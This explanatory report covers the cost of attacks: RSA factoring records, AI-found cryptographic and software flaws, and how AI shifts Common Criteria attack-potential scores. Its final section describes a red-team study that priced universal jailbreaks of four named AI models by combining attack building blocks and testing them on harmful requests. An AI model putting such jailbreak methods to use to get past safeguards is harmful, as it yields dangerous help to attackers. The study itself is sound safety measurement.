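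When a team receives reports faster than it can review them, the rate of confirmed flaws understates the rate of discovery. If a team receives 500 reports a week, of which 5% are valid, but can review only 50, people are finding 25 real flaws a week while the team confirms two or three. The confirmed rate is too low by a factor of ten, and after ten weeks about 225 valid reports will be waiting unread. A reward can also appear unclaimed when a claim for it is still in the backlog.

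## Cryptographic key lengths and the records they are extrapolated from

Cryptographers can often calculate how much work an attack would take before anyone carries it out, whereas people who run a bug bounty rarely know how much work went into a search. The calculation is possible because most attacks on ciphers are long computations with a predictable number of steps. Cryptographers often give this number, called the work factor, in bits, where n bits means 2^n steps. Buyers of products certified under Common Criteria also depend on this calculation, because the evaluators do not look for weaknesses in the algorithms themselves.

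### Trying every key

The most basic attack on a cipher is to try every possible key. A machine that tests 10^12 keys a second would need these times:

| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 20 hours |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 38,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.1 × 10^19 years |

On average the machine finds the key halfway through. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and costs the user almost nothing.

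Attackers can also use more machines. In 2025 the world's Bitcoin miners together computed about 10^21 hashes a second, and a hash is a short calculation roughly comparable to testing a key. Equipment that tested keys at that rate would try every 80-bit key in 20 minutes but would need about 11 billion years to try every 128-bit key.

One good check on this arithmetic is the search for a key to DES, a cipher with 56-bit keys that the US government adopted in 1977. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 to demonstrate that such keys were too short. In July 1998, the machine found the key to a public challenge in 56 hours. It tested about 90 billion keys a second, so searching every key would have taken a little over nine days, and the average search would take about four and a half. It found this key after testing about a quarter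 of the possibilities.

### Why RSA keys have to be longer

An attacker can break an RSA key by factoring its public number N. The best methods look for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N, which is much faster than trying every prime.

The number N = 1,649 can be factored using the squares of 41 and 43. Dividing 41² by N leaves a remainder of 32, and dividing 43² by N leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by N. The product 41 × 43 itself leaves 114, and 114 − 80 = 34, which shares the factor 17 with N. Dividing N by 17 gives 97, so N = 17 × 97.

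The number field sieve is the fastest published way to do this for large N on ordinary computers. It first collects a vast number of relations, which correspond to the remainders 32 and 200 in the example. It then solves a huge system of equations to find a combination of relations that forms a square. Separate machines can share the first stage, but the second needs closely connected ones. When a large group factored the 512-bit RSA-155 in 1999, the final stages took just over nine days on a Cray supercomputer, according to *Integer factorization records*.

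The number of steps grows roughly as

T(N) = exp[(64/9)^(1/3) × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)]

The work of breaking an RSA key with the number field sieve grows subexponentially with the key's length. Doubling an RSA key from 1024 to 2048 bits multiplies that work by only about 10^9, whereas doubling a cipher's key from 64 to 128 bits multiplies the work of trying every key by about 2 × 10^19.

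The formula leaves out a correction that changes slowly with N, so it cannot give a cost in dollars by itself. Cryptographers measure the computing time of a real factorization and use the formula only for the ratio between two sizes. This works well when the sizes are close. RSA-240 (795 bits) took about 1,000 core-years in 2019, where a core-year is one processor core working for a year. RSA-250 (829 bits) took about 2,700, which matches the formula's predicted ratio of 2.7.

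The estimate of the sieve's running time rested partly on unproven assumptions until November 2026, when six AI-generated papers from Google Research proved it without them. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) quotes Charles Guillemet, of the hardware-wallet maker Ledger, as pointing out that the papers contain no faster algorithm and do not change the basis for recommended key lengths. The proof guarantees that the sieve is as fast as people thought, but it doesn't rule out a faster method.

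### Two records in sixteen days

Most factoring records are for challenge numbers that the company RSA published. Some have names that count decimal digits and others names that count bits, so, as Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, warns, RSA-768 is smaller than RSA-260. These are some of the steps in the series:

| Date | Number | Size in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | RSA-130 | 430 |
| 1999 | RSA-155 | 512 |
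| 2005 | RSA-200 | 663 |
| 2009 | RSA-768 | 768 |
| 2019 | RSA-240 | 795 |
| February 2020 | RSA-250 | 829 |
| 3 September 2026 | RSA-260 | 862 |
| 19 September 2026 | RSA-896 | 896 |

Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260 using graphics processors and AI agents, according to kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, factored RSA-896 using its model Claude, as he announced in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026).

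Claude's part in the second record was engineering. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Claude also managed the work, which ran as a low-priority job between other tasks on up to 2,048 GPUs (technews, 2026, *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話*). The sieve itself did not get meaningfully faster. By the formula, RSA-896 is 6.7 times as hard as RSA-250, so it would have taken about 18,000 core-years on 2020 processors. Each GPU therefore did the work of about 600 of those cores.

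The long gap after RSA-250 and the two records in one month are weak evidence of how the difficulty of factoring changed between those dates. GPUs improved throughout the six and a half years, but it was in September 2026 that people with access to many of them decided to try, with AI reducing the specialist labour involved. A factoring record sets a firm upper limit on the effort needed to factor a number of that size, but its date depends on who takes an interest, as does the date on which somebody claims a bounty.

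### From 896 bits to 2048

For an 896-bit number, the expression inside exp[ ] in the formula comes to 56.74. For a 2048-bit number it comes to 81.02. The ratio of the two efforts is therefore

e^(81.02 − 56.74) = e^24.28 ≈ 3.5 × 10^10

The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) gives the same figure. Multiplying by the 30 GPU-years that RSA-896 took, and assuming that a GPU rents for $3 an hour, gives these costs:

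| Key | Effort compared with RSA-896 | GPU-years | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 | $790,000 |
| 1024 bits | 30 | 900 | $24 million |
| 2048 bits | 3.5 × 10^10 | 10^12 | $28 quadrillion |

Weis's fleet of 2,048 GPUs, running full-time, could factor a 1024-bit number in about five months. Factoring a 2048-bit number would take the same fleet about 500 million years, and the rental would cost more than 200 times the world's annual economic output.

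The 1024-bit estimate is fairly safe because it extrapolates only a factor of 30 beyond a completed computation. The 2048-bit estimate extrapolates more than ten orders of magnitude beyond that computation, and it ignores the growing memory requirement, which would probably raise the cost. But even if the true cost were a thousandth of the estimate, it would still be $28 trillion.

All of this assumes that the primes are properly random and that the attacker has to factor the number. The ROCA flaw cut the cost of breaking a 2048-bit key from one manufacturer to about $40,000 because the primes followed a pattern. In September 2026, researchers published an attack on "textbook" RSA, which omits the usual random padding of messages. Ferreira (2026), in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, says a government could carry out such attacks and names Apple's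 and Cloudflare's privacy services as possible targets, though the method is not yet very practical.

### A forecast from 2001

A key may have to protect data for decades, so its designer needs to know what an attack will cost in the future as well as today. Lenstra and Verheul (2001), in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, turned this into a calculation with a few explicit assumptions:

- DES gave adequate protection to commercial data in 1982, so a key is long enough in any later year if breaking it is as far out of reach as breaking DES was then.
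- The computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months.
- Attackers' budgets double every ten years.
- Better algorithms halve the work of factoring every 18 months, but bring no comparable progress against well-designed ciphers such as DES.

For a cipher whose only weakness is exhaustive search, the first three assumptions give a key length in year y of

56 + (y − 1982) × (1/1.5 + 1/10) bits

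For 2026 this comes to 90 bits. RSA keys have to grow faster because of the fourth assumption. The method scales up from the 512-bit factorization of 1999 using the sieve's formula, and requires about 2240 bits in 2026. Keys of 2048 bits stopped meeting the standard after 2022.

The factoring records fell well behind this forecast. The assumptions imply that a team with the resources used for the 1999 record could have factored a 1024-bit number by about 2016, yet the record at the end of 2026 is 896 bits. Between 1999 and 2026 the difficulty of the record number, measured by the formula, rose by a factor of about 250,000, or 18 doublings. Lenstra and Verheul's forecast for those 27 years was 36 doublings, 18 from better hardware and 18 from better algorithms, so the records rose by only as much as the hardware trend alone predicts.

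Factoring software may still have improved. The comparison assumes that the 1999 and 2026 teams spent similar amounts, and if the later team spent less, it could miss some of the algorithmic progress. Lenstra and Verheul also meant to be cautious, because underestimating attackers can expose secrets, whereas overestimating them leads to longer keys and slower computations.

NIST, the US standards institute, rates a 2048-bit RSA key at 112 bits of security and a 3072-bit key at 128. These ratings come from the same formula with a constant adjustment, and Cook puts the 862-bit RSA-260 at 74 bits on a similar basis. Germany's BSI recommends RSA keys of at least 3,000 bits.

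Both agencies also want users to leave RSA for post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers should not be able to solve quickly. NIST plans to discourage 2048-bit RSA after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. A June 2026 order requires US agencies to move their most valuable systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026).

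### The method nobody has found yet

The resources needed for a known attack are uncertain when evaluators score an attack on a smart card or a broker prices an exploit, but they can be estimated more precisely for a cryptographic key. The estimate of 10^12 GPU-years to break a 2048-bit RSA key may be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, but nobody expects the number field sieve to break one within hours. Almost all the uncertainty is about whether a better method exists, which could reduce the effort by any amount. A work factor is therefore an upper bound on the effort needed to break the key.

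In 1977 Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored the 129-digit RSA-129 in 1994. They had faster computers than Rivest could have expected, but they also had the quadratic sieve, which did not exist in 1977. Two years later another team used the number field sieve to factor the slightly larger RSA-130 in a fraction of the computer time.

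Lenstra and Verheul's trend can account for steady advances in cryptanalysis, but not for a single discovery that makes a whole family of keys easy to break.

### A smaller quantum computer for the same key

Peter Shor published such a discovery in 1994, though using it requires a quantum computer that nobody has built. The running time of Shor's algorithm grows so slowly with key size that longer RSA keys would give little protection. Qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, are prone to errors, so the computer needs many physical qubits for each reliable one.

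In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million noisy qubits could factor a 2048-bit number in eight hours. Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025). Both estimates assume the same quality of hardware, with about one error per thousand operations, so the whole reduction came from better algorithms and error correction.

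The total work hardly changed. Twenty million qubits for eight hours make 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits for a week make 168 million. Gidney's design reduces the size of the machine, which matters more than total work to an attacker who has to build one first.

These figures are less well supported than the estimates for ordinary computers because there is no series of records to extrapolate from. The largest number that *Is RSA broken?* lists as factored by Shor's algorithm on real hardware is 21. These figures depend instead on a design and on assumptions about how well its parts will work together at a scale nobody has tried.

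### HAWK: two years of review, then 60 hours

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that effectively halves its key strength. The model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000 in usage. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

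Halving a key's strength in bits reduces the number of steps in an attack to its square root. A machine that performs 10^12 steps a second needs about 10^19 years to break a scheme with 128 bits of strength, but only about seven months if the strength is 64 bits.

The $100,000 covers finding the attack. It excludes the computation needed to forge a signature, the researcher's time, and the cost of developing the model. It also comes from a search that succeeded, so it can understate what such discoveries cost in general. If the same kind of search fails on nine other schemes, the average cost of a discovery is $1 million. The case does show that two years without an attack was poor evidence that finding one would take more than two years of expert attention, since it took 60 hours.

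The same announcement included an attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how much security margin the full cipher has. Neither result affected any system in use.

### An attack that is faster only for enormous keys

An attack that scales better is not always faster in practice. In November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm, also found with AI, for certain problems on module lattices, the regular grids of points behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. A panel of cryptographers assessed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The algorithm's running time grows much more slowly than that of earlier attacks as n, one of the lattice's dimensions, increases, but at the sizes people use it needs vastly more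 computation. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest standard keys.

A hypothetical example shows how both statements can be true. Suppose one attack takes 2^n steps and another takes n^100. The second attack's step count grows more slowly, so it needs fewer steps once n passes about 1,000. But at n = 256 it takes 2^800 steps, while the first takes only 2^256.

The standards also keep n fixed at 256 and increase security by adding components, so the improvement does not apply directly to how they scale. CIRG nevertheless expects better versions of the attack soon, and cannot say whether they will make real keys easier to break. It recommends that users choose the highest security level their application can support and combine schemes based on different mathematics, so that one discovery does not break them all.

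CIRG also asks AI companies to report which systems resisted their attacks, what methods they tried and how much effort they spent. Anthropic had found no better attack of any kind on unstructured lattices, which lack the regularities the algorithm exploits. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that these lattices are secure. Publishing failed attacks would give cryptographers information that bug bounties rarely collect.

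### Undisclosed weaknesses

On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Their statement said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The agency did not name the affected systems (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

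Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods and have moved the migration of their own systems, which had been several years away, up to the first half of 2027.

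Nobody outside the small group with access can now say how much computation it takes to break a 2048-bit RSA key. The sieve would still need about 10^12 GPU-years. If the new weaknesses do concern RSA, as Prince's advice suggests, the real figure could be anywhere below that, and past factoring records don't help estimate it.

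## AI systems that find vulnerabilities, and what they do to effort ratings

The attack that broke HAWK targeted its mathematics, but most of the flaws AI models find are ordinary programming mistakes. Finding these mistakes and writing exploits for them used to take experts weeks or months. The Common Criteria tables award points for the expertise and time an attack requires, so a model that supplies expertise and saves time can lower a product's rating even though the product has not changed.

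### What the models have done in tests

In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' programs searched software for flaws without human help. The programs found 54 flaws in 54 million lines of code in four hours, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery* by CERT-EU, the team that helps the EU's institutions deal with cyber-attacks. The organisers had planted those flaws, but the programs also found 18 real ones.

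The $152 is the cost per task, and a program can finish a task without finding a flaw. If the programs found one flaw in every four tasks, each flaw would have cost about $600. The $152 also leaves out the work of building the programs.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release publicly, had found thousands of serious flaws, some in decades-old code. The company also tested whether the model could write exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in several hundred attempts, and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice. If both models made the same number of attempts at the same cost per attempt, the cost of a working exploit fell by a factor of about 90 in a few months.

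The 181 are successful attempts rather than separate flaws, so a few easy flaws may account for most of them. An attacker who controls the JavaScript engine still has to escape the browser's sandbox.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time, at 80% reliability, was 4.7 months. This raises the growth over a year from 2.8 times to 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend.

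The February estimate limits each model to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. An attacker who pays for more tokens may get further.

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A later version of Mythos Preview was the first to complete both of AISI's ranges. These results are strong evidence that a model can link separate steps into an attack, but weaker evidence that it could successfully attack networks whose staff would notice the intrusion and respond.

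Restricting access to such models keeps their capabilities from attackers only until open-weight models catch up. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards by further training. AISI found that the most capable one it tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, was four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. On a set of 70 tasks covering skills such as web exploitation and cryptography, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older (The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*).

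Newer models have followed, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, so these results probably understate what AI could do by December 2026.

### Twice as many disclosures, but few attacks

People are reporting more vulnerabilities, as we would expect if AI has made them easier to find. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026).

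AI cannot explain the whole rise. Greig (2026), in *Google*, notes that annual submissions to the US National Vulnerability Database had already grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that a few vendors account for many of this year's disclosures. The number of reports also depends on how many people are looking for vulnerabilities, as it does with bug bounties.

Google's analysts identified some flaws as probably found by AI. Half of these let an attacker run code on the victim's machine from a distance, compared with 26% of other flaws. The analysts think this is largely because researchers point their AI tools at important infrastructure. Their risk ratings are less alarming than the headline figure:

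| Google's rating | Probably found by AI | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
| Medium | 58% | 28% |
| Anything higher | about 3% | about 3% |

AI-found flaws were more often medium than low, but no more likely to be in the highest categories. The comparison is incomplete because vulnerability records have no standard label for flaws found by AI, and cloud companies often fix such flaws without publishing a record.

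Google saw attacks on only one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. But it counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. Excluding zero-days from the totals, the number of flaws that attackers first used after disclosure rose from about 2.6 a month to 6.6.

Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to compare the old and repaired versions of a program, work out what the repair changed and write an exploit from that. Starting from the repair greatly reduces the effort they need to find an attack.

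Publication can have the same effect when AI found the flaw. An AI agent from the company Hacktron discovered a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were within seven days.

*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 14 exploited flaws among 1,061 found with AI help, or 1.3%. That roughly matches VulnCheck's rate for all flaws, but with only 14 cases, the true rate could be from about 0.7% to 2.2%. VulnCheck's 1.3% is not comparable with Google's one in 431 (0.23%) because the two organisations keep different lists. VulnCheck counted nearly 500 exploited flaws in six months, while Google counted 141 in eight months.

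VulnCheck's rate is a poor measure of how much AI helps attackers, because it covers flaws that researchers found with AI and reported, often after the maker had prepared a fix. A criminal who finds a flaw with AI does not report it, and if investigators later discover the attack, they may be unable to tell that AI was involved.

The published records also cover only a small part of what the models have found. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 12 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations for defensive work. By July 2026 the project had reported more than 23,000 findings, but only 126 had been published as vulnerabilities, and attackers had used one of those 126. Some of the remaining findings may be duplicates or mistakes, but others may be real, unfixed flaws that anyone with a similar model could also find.

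Two widely quoted figures on attack speed seem to conflict. Google's *M-Trends 2026*, as CERT-EU reports, estimates that attackers exploit a flaw on average seven days before its patch comes out, compared with 63 days after in 2018. VulnCheck found that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, and that the share of exploited flaws showing signs of attack by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.

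The two organisations use different lists and starting points, and a mean can also misrepresent the typical flaw. If attackers exploit 40 flaws 40 days before the repair and 60 flaws 15 days after it, the mean is seven days before the repair, although attackers exploited most of the flaws after it. CERT-EU's conclusion that exploitation "typically" comes before a repair therefore does not follow from the mean. Both sets of figures do show that attackers have become faster.

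### Rescoring the firewall

The firewall used to illustrate the Common Criteria's general table had a flaw that an expert needed up to a month to find and exploit. The attack scored 10 points, just enough for the firewall to pass at AVA_VAN.2. If a public AI model lets a proficient person do the same work in a day, the score becomes:

| Factor | Expert without AI | Proficient person with AI |
|---|---|---|
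| Elapsed time | up to a month: 4 | up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | expert: 6 | proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | public: 0 | public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited: 0 | unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | standard: 0 |
| Total | 10 | 3 |

With a score of 3, the attack needs only Basic potential, and the firewall fails at every level.

The firewall would fail even if the attacker still had to be an expert, because a day of expert work scores 6. This matters because there is better evidence that AI speeds up experts than that it replaces them. Professionals ran the attacks on HAWK and Chrome described earlier. CERT-EU mentions FunkSec, an apparently unskilled criminal group that briefly became the world's most prolific ransomware gang using largely AI-generated tools. However, writing ransomware takes different skills from finding unknown flaws.

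The model may also add points to the attack's score as equipment. A model that anyone can download is standard equipment and adds no points, but Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to selected users, seems to count as bespoke under the Common Criteria methodology, which adds 7. An attack that needed such a model would score 3 + 7 = 10, and the firewall would keep its certificate. Once an equally capable open-weight model came out, perhaps four to seven months later, the score would drop to 3.

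The same reduction to a day's work by a proficient person has these effects on harder attacks:

| What the attack took before AI | Old score | New score | Highest level before | Highest level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, three months | 16 | 3 | AVA_VAN.3 | none |
| Expert, one month, critical information | 21 | 14 | AVA_VAN.4 | AVA_VAN.3 |
| Expert, three months, critical information | 27 | 14 | AVA_VAN.5 | AVA_VAN.3 |

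In the last two rows, the secrecy of the design accounts for 11 of the remaining 14 points. AI may weaken that protection as well. O'Donoghue asks whether attackers still need inside knowledge if they can reverse-engineer a product, that is, work out its design from the copy that customers receive. If a model can do this within the same day, both attacks score 3.

### A chip attack still needs a laboratory

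An attacker who wants to disturb a chip with a laser has to get hold of the machine, open the chip's package, and try many positions and timings on real hardware. AI can suggest where to aim and interpret the results, but it does not lower the price of the laser.

The attack used earlier as an example of exactly 31 points, the minimum for AVA_VAN.5, takes experts weeks at each step on a machine that costs over €200,000. With AI, the scores might be:

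| Who carries out the attack | Finding it | Repeating it | Total | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts without AI | 15 | 16 | 31 | AVA_VAN.5 |
| Proficient people with AI, in the same time | 12 | 14 | 26 | AVA_VAN.4 |
| Proficient people with AI, in under a day each | 8 | 11 | 19 | AVA_VAN.2 |

The middle row is the more plausible if running the machine takes up most of the time. Equipment contributes 11 points in every row, so the chip's score cannot fall as far as the firewall's did. The chip still loses its AVA_VAN.5 rating, because its original score was the minimum for that rating.

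The need for equipment protects a chip less when a cheap set-up is enough. EUCLEAK needed little equipment but took two years of intermittent research, which is the kind of work AI might shorten. An attacker would still have to get hold of each victim's device, whereas someone with an exploit for the firewall can use it against every copy connected to the internet.

### A rating with a date on it

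A Common Criteria rating estimates the effort an attack needed with the tools available when the laboratory evaluated the product. In *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, Zorz (2026) interviews Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University, whose laboratory builds the sec-certs tool. In her team's data, about six in ten of the vulnerabilities matched to certified products, excluding smart cards, became public after certification.

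The methodology allows for better tools in general terms, including ones that need little expertise and that others have distributed freely. An evaluator scoring the firewall today could therefore justify a total of 3 under the existing rules.

An existing certificate stays the same unless somebody starts a re-assessment of the product. Products with residual vulnerabilities are an obvious place to begin, because their evaluators have already found an attack and the laboratory only has to score it again with current tools.

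Repairs add another difficulty, because fixing an exploitable flaw triggers a new evaluation under the EU scheme. *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* (ICCC, 2026), by two officials of Italy's cybersecurity agency, warns that attackers can use AI to compare a repaired program with the old version in minutes. An owner who waits for the repaired version to be certified could be exposed for months to an attack that the repair helped to reveal.

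### Whether the ratings are obsolete

One view is that a rating based on scarce expertise means little when anyone can rent or download that expertise. AI may lower the points for time and skill several times during a certificate's five-year term. The Italian officials add that manufacturers are using AI to write increasingly complex products, which human evaluators struggle to analyse with normal resources. CERT-EU points out that attackers need only one working exploit, whereas defenders must check every finding and repair each flaw correctly.

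Others argue that makers and evaluators can use the same tools first. Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to defenders but not to the public. OpenSSL is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and AISLE's AI system found all 12 of the flaws its developers announced in January 2026. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, thinks that, for now, the most advanced models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws before its makers do. CERT-EU expects a difficult period followed by software with fewer flaws, because repairing a flaw removes it permanently.

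The defenders' head start may be short. ENISA, whose tables laboratories use for smart cards, gained access to Mythos 5 in September 2026, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026). Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen* reports that the access came after a three-month delay, and that both Anthropic and the US government had earlier restricted access to Mythos.

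If open-weight models catch up with closed ones in four to seven months, a three-month delay leaves European evaluators one to four months ahead of attackers who use open-weight models. For comparison, an AVA_VAN.5 evaluation of a new chip takes about three person-months. The head start could be longer for the most advanced skills, since CERT-EU expects closed models to keep their lead in complex exploitation for some time.

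The optimists have a good case for products whose makers use AI to look for flaws and can fix them quickly. Their case is weaker for older products that nobody maintains or that owners cannot update, such as the YubiKeys affected by EUCLEAK, because a flaw in those products remains while the cost of finding it falls.

Recalibrating the ratings could also mean either of two things. If laboratories account for AI when they score attacks and keep the current thresholds, the labels will keep their meaning, but many software products will fail. If committees instead lower the thresholds so that good products pass again and keep their certificates, a "Moderate" rating will mean resistance to a weaker attack than it does now.

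Evaluators who use AI could measure their failed searches better, because a laboratory can record the model, the number of attempts and the computing cost. If a model finds a flaw in 10% of its attempts, the chance of missing it is 90% after one attempt and about 4% after 30. A failed search is informative only about flaws the model can find, and laboratories that use the same model will all miss the flaws it can't find.

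### The conference in Rome

Certifiers, laboratories and manufacturers discussed AI at the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in Rome, held from 28 September to 1 October 2026. Tiziano Inzerilli, the coordinator of Italy's certification body, led the panel described in ICCC's *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*. Its topics included the "calculation of attack potential", the reliability of AI-assisted analysis and the danger that evaluators will lose their skills.

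Mirko Malacario of Italy's cybersecurity agency argued for adapting certification rather than replacing it, according to the abstract for ICCC's *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026). He and two colleagues had earlier proposed calculating attack potential automatically from public severity scores, which would make it practical to rescore thousands of products. But a flaw's basic severity score does not change when attackers get better tools, so the calculation would need another input to reflect AI.

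Laboratories are already experimenting with AI. ICCC's *Real-World Applications of AI in Common Criteria (for Labs and Vendors)* (2026) announces examples of successes and failures from one evaluation laboratory and stresses that another evaluator should be able to repeat the work and reach the same result.

Other talks in the ICCC programme covered what happens after certification. The chip maker NXP discussed moving from "certify before patching" to managing risk throughout a product's life. Germany's BSI and a laboratory reported on using an international method for handling patches, and Canada's certification body described how it monitors products it has certified. Faster maintenance would shorten the time customers rely on an outdated rating, whether or not the scoring tables change.

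O'Donoghue's industry group has been drafting a different way to grade software attacks, with three levels based mainly on the attacker's methods. The lowest covers basic testing with public tools, the next more advanced testing with home-made tools, and the highest deep analysis by people with expert knowledge of the target. This suits software better than a table designed for smart cards, but AI makes the levels harder to separate, because a public tool may now be able to do the deep analysis.

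The conference does not appear to have led to an agreed change in the points for time or expertise. The smart-card table that applies in the EU dates from February 2025, before any of the test results described above.

The panel's abstract names two draft standards, ISO/IEC 26160 and ISO/IEC 25959, meant to address the challenges AI poses for evaluation. The second applies attack potential to AI systems as targets. According to ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), eight editors from China, South Korea, Japan and the United States are writing realistic attack scenarios for it. These include adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model make mistakes, and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data. The editors want to measure the attack potential each scenario requires, and may later test their measures on a sample product.

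## The cost of breaking an AI model's safeguards

AI developers add safeguards, such as trained refusal and filters on inputs and outputs, to stop their models from giving harmful help. Someone who wants help with a nerve agent or malware has to get past these safeguards, which is called jailbreaking. Like a burglar facing a safe, this attacker is outside the system and must spend time or pay usage fees for every attempt, so the cost to break applies in much the same way.

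A break that works once is of little use for a long project. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes a universal break as a recipe that consistently gets harmful and accurate information out of a model over many exchanges. OpenAI reasons in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that serious help with a cyber-attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, so an attacker who needs a new break for each one faces steeply rising costs. If each break took ten minutes to find, 100 exchanges would add almost 17 hours of work to one project. An attacker who spent seven hours finding a universal break would already be better off, and could reuse it on the next project.

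### A price for four models

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, priced universal breaks for the leading models of four companies. They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A break counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

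The team collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from public sources, which can combine in more than 100 million ways. Software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester designed another 500. The team first tested each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of them, the team tested it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on at least half of those, on all 72.

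| Model | Universal breaks in 1,000 random candidates | Average cost of finding one at random | Universal breaks in 500 expert candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists | 0 |

The $58 and $278 are the money spent on testing each model divided by the number of breaks found. The random search therefore cost about $3,650 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These prices exclude the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit and the risk of getting caught. OpenAI, for example, can suspend the accounts of users who repeatedly ask for dangerous help.

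FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result for Grok 4.5 by saying that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested. An attack counted as a break if it worked in just one domain. Most of the breaks found by random search worked in only one, and the search found none for Grok 4.5 in biology.

### What goes into the dollar estimate

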